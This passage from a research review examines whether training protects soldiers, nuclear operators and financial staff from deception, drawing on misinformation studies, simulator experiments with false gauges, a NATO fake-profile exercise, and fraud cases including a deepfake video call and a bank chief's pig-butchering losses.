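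The way the researchers formed the groups is a more serious problem. They report random assignment but attribute the groups' very unequal sizes to differences in class size, which suggests they assigned whole classes rather than individuals. Classmates share instructors and experiences, so 372 people from a few classes provide less evidence than 372 people assigned separately. Still, a difference between classes seems unlikely to explain the gap between 3% and 27%.

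The study's evidence on resistance training is much less clear. Morgan and colleagues stress that the trainees had been taught to resist propaganda, and think such people are unlikely to be more suggestible than civilians. However, they tested no civilians and no one who hadn't yet taken the course, so the training might have halved the trainees' suggestibility or had no effect on it. Hunger and lack of sleep affected all the groups, so they can't explain the differences between groups, but they may have made everyone more suggestible than a rested person would be. The study also had no calm event for comparison. Trainees who reported more dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings under stress, were no more likely to accept false details, which is weak evidence against the idea that the most shaken people are the easiest to mislead.

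Most of the misinformation also came from the trainees' own side. They filled in the questionnaire in a classroom, after they had left the camp and eaten. Resistance training teaches people to distrust a captor, and the trainees had no reason to distrust a researcher's form.

The researchers measured memory rather than action. They had no time to interview the trainees, so they don't know whether the trainees remembered a weapon or had only come to believe there must have been one. Either a false memory or a false belief could do harm if a guard later reported seeing an authorisation that nobody had shown him. A log written at the time would protect against both, since it doesn't depend on what the guard remembers.

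### A missile attack that never happened

False memories can last much longer than a day or two. In *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013) followed 249 Dutch soldiers who went to Afghanistan for four months in 2010. Two months after the soldiers came home, the researchers interviewed them about stressful events there. At the end of the interview, the researchers described a harmless missile attack on the base on New Year's Eve, which had not happened, and asked whether the soldier had experienced it. The description included details such as the sound of the explosion and the sight of gravel afterwards. Seven months later, the soldiers filled in a questionnaire about their deployment that included the attack as one item in a list.

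The analysis covered the 213 soldiers who had correctly said at the interview that they had not experienced the attack and who answered the later questionnaire. On the questionnaire, 55 of them (26%) reported that they had experienced it. Lommen and colleagues cite a review in which about 31% of participants, on average, formed memories that included the misinformation. The methods differ too much for a close comparison, but there is no sign here that soldiers are much more resistant to misinformation than the people psychologists usually test.

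Arousal played a smaller part than one might expect. The researchers measured it with five questions about symptoms such as being constantly on edge, and by itself it had no significant relation to who reported the attack. What mattered was arousal combined with the number of stressful events, out of a list of 24, that the soldier had experienced in Afghanistan. If H is the number of points by which a soldier's arousal score exceeds the average, their statistical model implies that each additional stressful event raises the logarithm of the odds of reporting the false attack by:

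0.12 + 0.06 × H

For a soldier of average arousal, each additional event multiplies the odds by about 1.13. For a soldier who scores two points above average, the multiplier is about 1.27, so five additional events would more than triple the odds. For the calmest soldiers, who scored nearly two points below average, the number of events made almost no difference to the odds.

To explain the pattern, Lommen and colleagues suggest that arousal helps people store new information, and that a soldier who has been through many real attacks finds another one plausible and easy to picture. This is reasonable, but it concerns arousal at the moment of hearing the false story, whereas the questions were about the previous month. The study therefore offers some evidence about persistently tense soldiers, but not about what happens when a deceiver suddenly frightens a calm one. Soldiers who scored lower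 on a test of abstract reasoning were also more likely to report the invented attack. Together, all these factors explained only 12% to 18% of the variation.

There is only weak evidence here that having deployed before protects soldiers from this kind of deception. Soldiers on their first deployment made up about 43% of those who enrolled and 55% (30 of 55) of those who reported the false attack, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Because those 30 soldiers had no earlier deployment, it is less likely that the false reports came from confusing the invented attack with a real one on a previous tour.

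The finding depends on one questionnaire item, which some soldiers may have misread. The study also had no control group that heard nothing about the attack. People often report more events as time passes, and for the real events on the list the increase averaged 10%. If reports of the invented attack would have risen by a similar amount anyway, the misinformation accounts for about 16 of the 26 percentage points. The researchers didn't measure behaviour, and they doubt that such a mild suggestion would have changed it. Stronger suggestions can change behaviour, and they cite an experiment by Geraerts and colleagues in which people who came to believe, falsely, that egg salad had made them ill as children later avoided eating it.

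### Fake profiles on a NATO exercise

*The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019) describes an experiment that the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, ran in 2018 during a military exercise in an allied country. A team from the centre joined the "red team", the group that plays the enemy, to find out how much it could learn about the soldiers online and whether it could use this information to make them neglect their duties.

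After three or four weeks of preparation, the researchers set up Facebook pages that seemed to be about the exercise and used advertisements to draw soldiers to them. The pages led to closed groups, where the researchers asked soldiers about their units and their work. They impersonated real members of the armed forces with four fake profiles and invented a person for a fifth. Facebook's friend suggestions helped them find more soldiers.

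*Camouflage for the Digital Domain* (Bay, Batrla and Twetman, 2020) reports that the team used about $60 of advertisements to identify more than 150 soldiers, locate several battalions and follow troop movements. The team also persuaded some soldiers to leave their positions against orders, which is about as clear an unsafe action as an experiment on soldiers is likely to record.

How often this worked is unknown, because Bay and Biteniece withhold the exact methods and their success for reasons of operational security. They say that every soldier whom they targeted through direct deception gave away a phone number, an email address and pictures of equipment. They don't say how many soldiers that was, so the apparent failure rate of 100% could describe three people or fifty. The figure of 150 can't be used as the total, because it may include soldiers whom the team identified from public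 information without deceiving them.

It is also unclear how much emotion mattered. *Attacking Soldiers on Social Media* (Schneier, 2019) quotes Janis Sarts, the centre's director, as saying that "everybody has a button", which might be money, an appealing date or something to do with the family. The team found material for such lures, including a married serviceman who was using dating apps, but the published accounts don't identify which stories made soldiers leave their posts. A false order from a supposed comrade might have been enough. Soldiers may also be quicker to leave a position on an exercise than in a war, when doing so could get people killed.

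Some soldiers recognised the deception. The armed forces reported several of the fake pages and profiles, and once circulated a warning about a page. Facebook shut down two of the four impersonating profiles within two hours and a third within a day, partly because of reports and partly because its own systems detected suspicious activity. The pages about the exercise stayed up for two weeks before they were removed because of reports. The closed groups, the invented person and the fourth impersonator remained active to the end.

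Large numbers can help the defenders as well as the attacker in this kind of attack, because a force can detect a deception that most of its members miss. If 100 soldiers see a fake page and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody reports it is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. But a report after two weeks doesn't recover what soldiers have already given away. A deceiver can also avoid having many potential reporters by writing privately to one person, as the supposed woman in Ukraine did with the Strategic Command employee.

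The US Army now seems to rely on soldiers' colleagues as much as on their own vigilance. In Army Times' *Soldiers being contacted by adversaries on LinkedIn, Reddit, Army says* (2025), Scott Grovatt, a regional special agent in charge, says foreign adversaries target soldiers on such sites every day. Many soldiers look for second jobs there and may end up working for a foreign power without knowing it. Grovatt wants team and squad leaders to explain the danger and to step in if they overhear a worrying conversation in the barracks. Nobody has published a test of this approach, but it resembles the consultation among nurses that may have protected patients in Rank and Jacobson's study.

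Seniority may not help much either. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* describes a NATO exercise in late 2025 in which experienced operational planners received accurate written reports and a fabricated news video. They repeatedly ignored the reports and ordered military action against a fictional region because of the video. The account comes from Reality Defender, which made the video and sells deepfake detection software, and it gives no numbers. The company says this "was not a failure of training", but it had no untrained group to compare the planners with.

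### What stress exposure training improves

The best evidence in favour of military training comes from research on how to help people perform under stress, rather than on deception. Stress exposure training, also known as stress inoculation training, has three phases. Trainees learn what stress does to people, practise ways of coping with it, and then use these while the trainer gradually makes conditions more stressful. The method began in the 1970s as a treatment for phobias. *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?* classes training for captivity as a form of stress exposure training, which connects this research with places like Survival School.

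Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants, all of which compared trained people with a control group. They measured the effects with a correlation, r, that can be converted to the d used for lie-detection experiments. If the trained and untrained groups are of equal size:

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

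The training reduced anxiety about a particular task, such as giving a speech or taking a test, with an effect size of r = 0.51 (d of about 1.2). It also reduced general anxiety at the time (r = 0.37, d of about 0.8) and improved performance (r = 0.30, d of about 0.6). The smallest of these effects is nearly twice the average benefit of lie-detection training. Saunders and colleagues remark that reducing anxiety is easier than improving performance.

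Some of the calming effect probably came simply from taking part in a programme. The reduction in task anxiety was r = 0.59 when the control group did nothing, but 0.38 when it spent the same time on another activity. The effect on performance depended less on what the control group did, although this result rested on only 11 comparisons. Performance improved much more when people acted out the coping skills (r = 0.48) than when they imagined the stressful situation (r = 0.16). This is consistent with Loewenstein's claim that calm people can't foresee how a strong feeling will affect them.

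A later meta-analysis, *Pressure Training for Performance Domains* by Low, Sandercock and colleagues, covered 14 studies of people practising the skills of their job or sport under pressure. Ten of the studies were on sport and four on police shooting, with 394 participants in all. Without one study that had an unusually large effect, the average benefit was g = 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.94). The control groups practised just as much but without the pressure, so the pressure itself must have helped.

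*Facing the fear* describes a study in which 17 police officers had three one-hour sessions of shooting practice. Some fired at cardboard targets, and the others faced an opponent who fired back with soap cartridges that hurt. At the start, all of them shot worse at a live opponent than at cardboard. By the end, the officers who had practised against an opponent no longer did, while the others were as badly affected as before.

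Pressure training seems to help people perform well while anxious, rather than make them calm. Low and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Oudejans and Pijpers in which trained and untrained people were both still anxious at the final test, but only the trained people performed well. Performing well despite anxiety is very close to the composure an operator needs, and this is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes training can protect people from emotional lures.

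But neither meta-analysis included resistance to deception as an outcome. The trainees gave speeches, sat tests, threw darts, putted golf balls and shot at targets. More recent work on people in dangerous jobs has the same gap. In *The Benefit of Mental Skills Training on Performance and Stress Response*, Jensen, Bernards and colleagues (2020) compared two mental training programmes with the usual training in 203 US Marines and measured operational performance, cognitive performance and bodily signs of stress. *Proactive psychological programs designed to mitigate posttraumatic stress injuries among at-risk workers* reviews 42 studies of programmes for groups such as nurses and police officers. Their outcomes include burnout, reported stress and heart rate.

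Whether the benefit would carry over depends on what goes wrong when an emotional lure succeeds. Suppose a caller claims to be holding a bank officer's child, and the officer knows the correct procedure but is too frightened to follow it. Practice under pressure might well help, particularly if the officer has rehearsed that procedure while a trainer shouted down the telephone. Practice at something else might not help as much. According to Low and colleagues, researchers have tested people only on the skills they practised, so nobody knows whether a tennis player who trains her serve under pressure also plays better groundstrokes under pressure. They found only one study that tested people again after a delay, so how long the benefit lasts is almost as uncertain.

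Many of the West Point cadets were calm enough to notice that something was odd, but they still did what a colonel had told them to do. Stress exposure training might even make this worse if it drills people to carry out a task without hesitating, because a deceived person usually needs to stop and check. Some lures also aren't stressful. A soldier who enjoys hearing from an attentive stranger every evening has no reason to use skills he learned for coping with fear.

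## Nuclear crews shown false readings

Researchers have deceived reactor operators with false instrument readings rather than emotional appeals. A gauge that wrongly shows normal pressure isn't frightening or flattering, so these experiments can't show whether an operator would stay composed when faced with an emotional lure. They do show what highly trained people do when their information is false, as it is for anyone who has fallen for a lure. If training keeps the reactor safe even when operators have been fooled, it must work by some means other than helping them recognize the deception.

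None of the simulator experiments described here tested emotionally targeted deception on a licensed reactor crew, and none involved a crew in charge of nuclear weapons. Research on false instrument readings is also scarce. *Support for Reactor Operators in Case of Cyber-Security Threats* (Smidts, Ray and colleagues, 2019) found little research on how operators respond to cyberattacks. *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) lists 17 incidents at nuclear organisations since 1992, four of which began with phishing. Three of those four leaked data and the other was espionage, but the list doesn't show whether anyone in a control room received the messages.

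### Two operators at Idaho

In 2010 the Stuxnet worm took control of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility and made the control room's displays falsely show normal operation so that nobody would intervene. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes a test of a similar deception on two licensed operators. Sandia National Laboratories researchers ran the test in a full-scale simulated control room at Idaho National Laboratory. The operators had 60 years of experience between them and worked through ten scenarios in three days (Adams, 2019, slides with the same title).

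The researchers analysed six of the scenarios, all leaks of the water that cools the reactor core. In three scenarios, two normally closed valves opened over 20 seconds and stuck, which let high-pressure water into pipes that could not withstand it. In the other three, a relief valve stuck open. For each kind of leak, the displays were accurate in one scenario and showed falsely normal readings in the other two.

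Adams and colleagues expected the false readings to make the plant less safe, the work harder and the operators less satisfied with their own performance. But the core had enough cooling every time, and the operators' ratings of their workload and performance did not differ significantly. Eye tracking showed that they had looked towards the false displays, so they hadn't avoided the deception by looking elsewhere. Adams concludes that operators keep the plant safe "by following procedures, not by diagnosing issues".

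Nuclear crews' emergency training is partly a legacy of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Despite alarms, the operators did not understand that the reactor was losing coolant, and about 40% of its fuel melted (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2023, *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory in nuclear power research*). Afterwards, the US regulator required every plant to have a simulator and practise emergencies on it, and the industry began teaching operators to protect the cooling first, whatever the alarms indicate. A crew that follows this rule doesn't need to know whether a broken valve or a hacker caused the problem, because the reactor needs cooling in either case.

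Other high-stakes operators may not have such a convenient rule. A bank officer can usually hold a payment for an hour without much harm, but a nurse who delays a drug to check the order may injure the patient if the order was genuine, so she has to judge which mistake would be worse.

One crew of two is very little evidence, and the order of the scenarios weakens it further. The operators saw the accurate displays on the first day, so that they wouldn't become suspicious, and the false ones later. They said afterwards that they had spent the first day trying to diagnose each fault and had then switched to following the procedures. They had also had trouble finding the right panels at first. By the time they saw the false readings, they were more settled and no longer diagnosing, which could have hidden any harm the readings caused.

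The automatic safety systems, which protect the core regardless of the operators' training, may also explain much of the success. The simulator's logs showed that these systems acted before the operators did in some scenarios. Adams and colleagues did not run the same leaks with nobody at the controls, which would have shown how much the operators contributed.

The operators did remark in a few scenarios that something was wrong with the indicators, and once joked that "it could be a cyber-attack". One scenario reminded them of Three Mile Island, and the researchers had modelled its stuck relief valve on that accident. Experienced operators know the accident well, just as the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study knew Valium, and a less famous fault might have been harder to handle. But a real shift has more people, including someone who can go and look at the equipment, so a real crew might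 have noticed more.

### Frozen gauges at Halden

*Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot study at the Halden laboratory in Norway that separates noticing a fault from suspecting a deceiver. The simulated attackers broke into the system that controls steam pressure at the turbine and raised the pressure while a script froze the readings at their earlier values. If nobody intervened, the reactor pressure would rise until safety valves opened and the plant shut down.

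The operator knew how the reactor normally behaves and realised that something was wrong, but did not suspect an attack. As at Idaho, existing safety procedures were enough to bring the plant to a safe state. Role training and experience gave the operator a useful but limited ability to recognise problems with the machine. An operator can notice that a steady pressure reading doesn't fit with everything else without suspecting deception.

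When the researchers told the operator that there might be a cyberattack, the operator began to doubt other readings as well. Some of this doubt is sensible, since an attacker who can freeze one gauge may be able to falsify another. But a crew needs readings to make decisions, and distrusting accurate ones could also cause an accident. The refresher that made German office staff more suspicious of all email had a similar drawback.

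In a later experiment, eight operators each handled four simulated faults that could have been either technical failures or attacks. Before the last two, the researchers warned them of a possible cyber incident. According to Nystad, the warning made no significant difference to how the operators rated their workload, their understanding of the situation or their confidence. However, three of the eight raised the possibility of an attack, four times in all, always after the warning. Chance alone would produce that split about one time in sixteen, so it is only a hint that the warning made them more suspicious. Eight people are also too few to rule out a moderate effect on the ratings.

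Interviews with 20 operators and managers from four crews in the United States and Sweden fit the same pattern. The crews would investigate any abnormal reading, but most would first assume a technical failure, which is reasonable because equipment failures are far more common than attacks. They had no specific procedures for a cyberattack and would follow the existing ones, make the plant safe and diagnose the problem later.

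Air traffic controllers were even slower to suspect an attack. Nystad describes an online exercise in which five licensed controllers saw increasingly strange radar pictures. The altitude labels of three aircraft were plainly wrong in the third scenario, but nobody suspected an attack until the last one, when aircraft jumped back to earlier positions and a message from the intruders appeared on the screen. The controllers then tried to enable the aircraft to land without their help. They had no experience of cyberattacks, and their role training evidently hadn't made up for that.

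### When following the procedure is not enough

The Idaho conclusion that operators succeed without diagnosing depends on the procedure leading to the right action despite the false reading. Larger studies include cases where the procedure might not do so. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) compared how 14 licensed crews performed at Halden with the predictions of human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for estimating how often operators will fail at a task. The false readings represented broken instruments rather than an attack, but a gauge stuck at the wrong value looks the same to the crew whatever the cause.

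*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) describes the best test. The reactor's steam generators, which carry heat away from the core, had lost their water supply. When the water level falls below 12% in two of the three generators, the crew should start "bleed and feed", which means pumping cold water into the reactor and letting hot water out through relief valves. But two of the three gauges stuck a little above 12% while the true level fell to zero, so a crew that waited for the gauges to show the required drop would never have started the procedure.

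All ten crews that completed this scenario started bleed and feed no later than 25 minutes after the generators had run dry. This is the strongest result in favour of trained crews, since following that instruction literally would have failed. But some crews may have started without recognising that the gauges were wrong, since the guidance also allows bleed and feed when reactor pressure is high because the generators are no longer removing heat. With only ten crews, the true failure rate could also plausibly be as high as 31%, even though none failed.

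In another scenario, a steam generator tube burst just after a steam pipe had broken, and the radiation readings that would normally reveal a burst tube were missing. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) reports that most of the successful crews reached the correct procedure by working out what had happened from other instruments, mainly the rising water level in the damaged generator, rather than by following a written instruction to switch to it. These crews relied on diagnosis, which the Idaho operators said they didn't do.

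An older American study, *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), supports the same conclusion. It analysed 38 simulator runs by crews from two plants. One of the two simulated emergencies was the same general type of coolant leak as those at Idaho. In a number of cases, the crews' own assessment of the situation allowed them to deal with problems that the procedures did not fully cover.

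The two results are compatible. A general rule such as "keep the core cooled" still works when a crew is wrong about the cause, so crews can manage much of an event without recognising what is wrong. A specific instruction such as "act when the level reaches 12%" depends on an accurate gauge. If a false value stops the procedure from starting the right action, the crew needs to recognise at least part of the problem or have a second reading.

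Bye describes a study of US operators in which instrument failures and other degraded indications were "extremely challenging to the crews", and every crew handled something inappropriately in every scenario. In the 14-crew study, every crew failed the same few tasks. However, the researchers had set stricter time limits than a normal safety analysis would, and some crews that missed a limit later brought the accident under control.

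Bye also writes that "training trumped all" in many of these cases, because crews can practise ways round a poor procedure or display. This is an expert's judgement from watching the runs. All the crews were licensed, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The problems Bye has in mind are also ones a trainer could foresee.

Nystad warns that operators can "go passively through procedure" when they should be monitoring the plant and forming hypotheses about it. Crews in the 14-crew study sometimes misread or skipped steps, even when the wording was clear and they were signing off each step as they completed it. Bye cites a Halden experiment by Braarud and Johansson in which crews that consulted one another and thought beyond the written guidance diagnosed complicated faults faster, but had no advantage with textbook faults. An employer that tests its crews only on textbook faults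 could therefore easily fail to notice which crews are passive.

A deceiver who knows the procedures could exploit that passivity by choosing false readings that lead the crew, step by step, to do something harmful. Smidts and colleagues also worry that an attack disguised as an equipment fault could persuade operators to bypass the plant's safety systems. Such attacks should work better on crews that have learned to trust their procedures, much as West Point's training in obedience may have helped the invented colonel. According to Hall and colleagues, the Sandia experiment assumed an unsophisticated attacker with no knowledge of the plant's procedures. The Sandia team planned to study attempts to make operators choose the wrong procedure, which would be a much harder test than hiding a leak.

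### Second readings and second people

A second operator is a check on the first only if the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each has a probability p of accepting a false reading, and let r be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If each of two operators has a 10% chance of being fooled and their errors are unrelated, both will be fooled 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the figure rises to 5.5%. If they always err together, it is 10%, so the second operator adds no protection. Two people looking at the same falsified screen are probably closer to the last case. A colleague who reads a gauge on the pipe itself, or an analogue dial with its own wiring, is a much better check.

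Software can use the same principle without depending on an operator becoming suspicious. Smidts and colleagues built a system to tell attacks from ordinary faults, using measurements collected by equipment that is separate from the plant's network and hidden from it. They tuned the system on 11 simulated events and tested it on 15 others, all of which it classified correctly. The researchers designed the attacks themselves, so a real attacker might do better.

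Nuclear weapons crews work under stricter versions of these checks. The United States requires two-person control, which means at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon or to certain critical components and codes. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. The rule is meant to stop one person from acting alone, whether that person is malicious, ill or deceived. Someone who had won one officer's affection would still have to deal with the other.

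Two people who receive the same false order could both believe it, so launch crews also authenticate messages. They compare a code in the order with secret material that they already hold, and they may not carry out an order without a valid code. This check is independent of how frightening or persuasive the message sounds, and an impostor who controls the message still doesn't control the material in the safe. A valid code shows that the order came through the authorised system, but a leader deceived by a false warning of attack could still have issued it.

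Both rules rely on people to follow them, and Hofling's nurses had a clear rule too. Two-person control is harder to break because it usually takes two people to do so, and some of the equipment enforces it physically, for example by requiring two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn at the same time. Most hospital wards and offices have nothing comparable.

The US military's personnel reliability programme screens people who work with nuclear weapons for their physical and mental health, use of alcohol and drugs, conduct and attitude to the work. Supervisors and colleagues keep watching for changes after approval. Civilian plants do something similar. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, from the American nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, describes extra security screening and behavioural observation for people who work with digital plant equipment.

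Such screening may remove some people who would be easy to exploit, such as an officer with a serious drinking problem. But it assesses a person's history and present condition, not how often they would give in to a well-made lure. A healthy, sober and conscientious person can still want to help a friend in trouble. To test whether screening makes staff less likely to give in, an employer would have to send the same lures to screened and unscreened staff.

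Two-person control also covers only the tasks it is applied to. It can stop an officer from handling a weapon alone, but not from typing secrets to a stranger at home, as the Strategic Command employee did.

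## Fraud and espionage against professionals

Court files and official reviews sometimes record in detail how criminals and spies deceived professionals. These records can show that someone's training failed to prevent a particular disaster, and often which check was missing. They can't show how often training prevents disasters, because an officer ignoring a flirtatious stranger doesn't lead to a court case or a review.

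Court files can't show how well security training works, because they leave out the trained people who were approached and didn't give in. Suppose ten trained officers gave secrets to strangers online. The files would be the same whether strangers had approached 20 trained officers, which would make the training look nearly worthless, or 10,000, in which case it may have worked very well. It also means little that all ten had taken security courses, since people with access to secrets generally have to take them. The records are more useful for finding out how a trained person came to fail, and who or what eventually stopped the damage.

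### A retired officer and a dating site

David Slater, the Strategic Command employee who sent secrets to a correspondent on a dating site, had plenty of training. He had spent 39 years on active and reserve duty, according to Courthouse News' *Retired Army officer pleads guilty to sharing secrets on foreign dating website* (2025). The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists seven courses he took over three days in August 2021, around when he started the job. They covered subjects such as unauthorised disclosure and information that foreigners may not see, and two were about recognising and reporting foreign spying. He also signed an agreement acknowledging that disclosure could cause "irreparable injury" to the United States.

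About six months later, Slater began attending classified briefings on the war in Ukraine. In the first message quoted in the indictment, from 7 March 2022, his correspondent asked only whether he trusted an American intelligence claim about Russian troops. Four days later she asked what was on the screens "in the special room". On 15 March she called him "my secret informant love", and on 18 March she asked whether NATO and President Biden had a secret plan to help her country. Slater sent secret information to her about military targets on 28 March and about Russian military capabilities on 13 April.

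The messages appealed to affection and probably to a wish to help a country under attack. They may also have flattered him, since she praised him for hearing news first. Nobody explained his motive at the plea hearing, so it's unclear which feeling mattered most.

Slater may not have recognised who was asking, but he almost certainly recognised that she was asking for secrets. She called him her "secret agent", and he didn't need training to see that something was wrong. He is also unlikely to have forgotten the rule against giving her secrets, which applied whether she was a real Ukrainian woman or a Russian spy. He therefore failed because he lost his composure or was unwilling to follow the procedure, and another lesson in spotting spies would probably not have prevented it.

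The correspondent may not have deceived him. Court documents don't show who she was or whether she was working for Ukraine or Russia, according to AP's *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years* (2025). If she was a real Ukrainian who wanted to help her country, she persuaded him through emotion more than she deceived him.

Training in reporting suspicious contacts could have helped only if Slater had reported himself or a colleague had noticed the private messages. Police arrested Slater in March 2024, almost two years after the messages. In October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and fined him $25,000, as Brading reports in *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*.

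### A banker who lost his bank

Shan Hanes was chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas, a farming town of about 2,000 people. He had worked for the bank and its predecessor for 30 years and had chaired the Kansas Bankers Association. *Victim or Perpetrator?* (Engen, 2025) reports that in a 2022 interview he named awareness of cryptocurrency as a top priority for his board.

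Hanes then fell for a cryptocurrency fraud known as "pig butchering", in which a scammer befriends a victim online, recommends an investment, and shows false profits on a fake website or app to draw in larger and larger sums. Someone befriended Hanes on WhatsApp and persuaded him to invest a little. When the app showed gains, the scammer told him to pay more to "unfreeze" them. Hanes emptied his own accounts, then stole $60,000 from his daughter's college fund, $40,000 from his church and $10,000 from his investment club.

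He finally used the bank's money, initiating ten wire transfers totalling $47.1 million between 30 May and 7 July 2023, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024). The bank had only $13.7 million of capital, and regulators closed it on 28 July.

The scam seems to have worked on Hanes first through trust and greed, and later through desperation to recover what he had lost. This is partly guesswork, because he has never fully explained himself. At his sentencing he said he had been duped.

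Staff at Heartland followed the rule that more than one person must handle each transfer, but it didn't help because the employees who approved the wires were Hanes's subordinates. The chief financial officer, who approved eight of the wires, was also responsible for reporting suspicious activity to the authorities. A subordinate who takes the chief executive's word for a payment adds almost no protection, like a second operator looking at the same falsified screen.

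Staff broke the bank's daily limit on how much one person could send. The limit was $5 million until 24 June, when the board cut it to $3 million. Three of the seven earlier wires exceeded the old limit, and all three later ones exceeded the new one. The inspector general believes that if staff had followed the bank's policies, they would not have processed the wires that ruined it. The review's figures partly support this. They imply that the six excessive wires came to at least $38 million, which leaves at most about $9 million for the other four, and the bank's capital could have absorbed that loss. But a daily limit only slows a determined sender. At $3 million a day, Hanes could have sent the whole $47.1 million in 16 working days, and more working days than that passed between the first wire and the last.

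The inspector general also blames the staff's lack of awareness of cryptocurrency scams and recommends telling banks more about them. Knowing about them might have helped, but the staff already had good reason to be suspicious. In April 2022, the month the review uses for comparison, the bank sent 16 wires, and only one exceeded $1 million. The ten wires in 2023 ranged from $1.4 million to $10.3 million, and the paperwork named a cryptocurrency platform. Hanes was probably better informed about cryptocurrency than most of his employees. The review's other suggestion, that a bank's board should have to approve its largest transfers, seems more promising because it involves people who don't work for the chief executive.

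The people who finally refused Hanes had much less training in banking than he did. On 5 July he asked Brian Mitchell, a farmer who also owned a chain of cinemas, for a $12 million loan, and showed him an account on his phone that seemed to hold $40 million. Mitchell refused, and when he heard the following week that Hanes had wired $12.4 million of the bank's money in three days, he told a director. Hanes then asked the board to borrow another $18 million, and the directors, most of whom were farmers and local business owners, unanimously refused.

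These people had no online friend to trust and no losses of their own to win back through the scheme, and Hanes wasn't their boss. Their decision was also easier, because by then he was asking for enormous sums and struggling to explain why. The board had been less sceptical earlier that month, when one director, Jim Tucker, believed that an unusually large wire was to help a young borrower. The refusals came too late to save the bank. A judge sentenced Hanes to 293 months in prison, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024), and the failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund about $54 million.

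### A video call with a false finance chief

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The message was about a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first. He then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, and over about a week he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million).

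The other people on the call were deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, explains how police think the fraud worked, without naming Arup. The fraudsters made a recording from public videos of the finance chief, so nobody on the call could respond to the employee. After giving him some instructions, they made an excuse to end the meeting and sent the rest by instant message.

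The employee recognised that the first message might be false, but the call seems to have reassured him. The fraudsters had arranged the call, so it wasn't an independent check. If he had rung the finance chief on a number from the company directory, he would probably have discovered the fraud before paying anything. Instead, he discovered it when he later contacted the head office. The demand for secrecy also gave him a reason not to ask a colleague. Talking to colleagues may be what protected most of the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study.

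We can learn less about training from the Arup case than from the others, because the official account doesn't describe what training the employee had or whether any rule required him to call back. We also don't know whether the secret request from a senior executive aroused loyalty or anxiety, or whether he just obeyed an instruction, as Hofling's nurses may have done with Dr Smith.

Hong Kong police advise people on suspicious video calls to ask the other person to turn their head, to ask questions that test their identity, and to verify requests for money by telephone. Questions would probably have exposed the Arup recording, but they may not expose an impostor who can reply. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, told the World Economic Forum in *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that he later used open-source software to make a live deepfake of himself in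 about 45 minutes. He found the result unconvincing, but a skilled criminal with more time could presumably do better, so a telephone call to a known number is the safer check.

Publicity about the Arup fraud didn't prevent a similar one. In May 2024, about three months after police described the Arup case to the press, an employee of another multinational spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call with a fake finance chief and then sent almost HK$4 million. Other employees may have remembered the news and refused such requests, but the police would have heard about few of those refusals.

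### A fraud that a bank stopped

In business email compromise, criminals break into or imitate an email account or another means of communication to get someone to send them a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a city government in Oregon that lost more than $6 million this way in April 2025 but got the transfer recalled because a bank asked a question.

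The previous month, a property buyer in Missouri had wired more than $1.3 million to the same account, following instructions in an email that appeared to come from the title company handling the sale. The FBI arranged for the receiving bank to freeze the account. When the city's money arrived, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money.

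City staff had already failed to stop the fraud, and the FBI doesn't say what training they had. People at another organisation protected the city. They had a specific reason to distrust the account and didn't have to judge whether an email looked genuine. Luck also helped, because the criminals had reused an account the FBI already knew about.

Banks and police can sometimes recover money after a successful deception. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze about $1.16 billion in 3,900 incidents and froze 58% of it, though that rate covers only the cases in which it tried, not fraud in general. In March of that year, police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered more than $670,000 from another scam involving digital impersonation, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). Secrets that have been disclosed and drugs that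 a nurse has already given can't be recovered in this way.

Outsiders can also interrupt a deception in progress. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't yet know they were being defrauded. Most of these people were presumably not professionals at work, but the figure suggests that an employer can't rely much on victims to report a deception.

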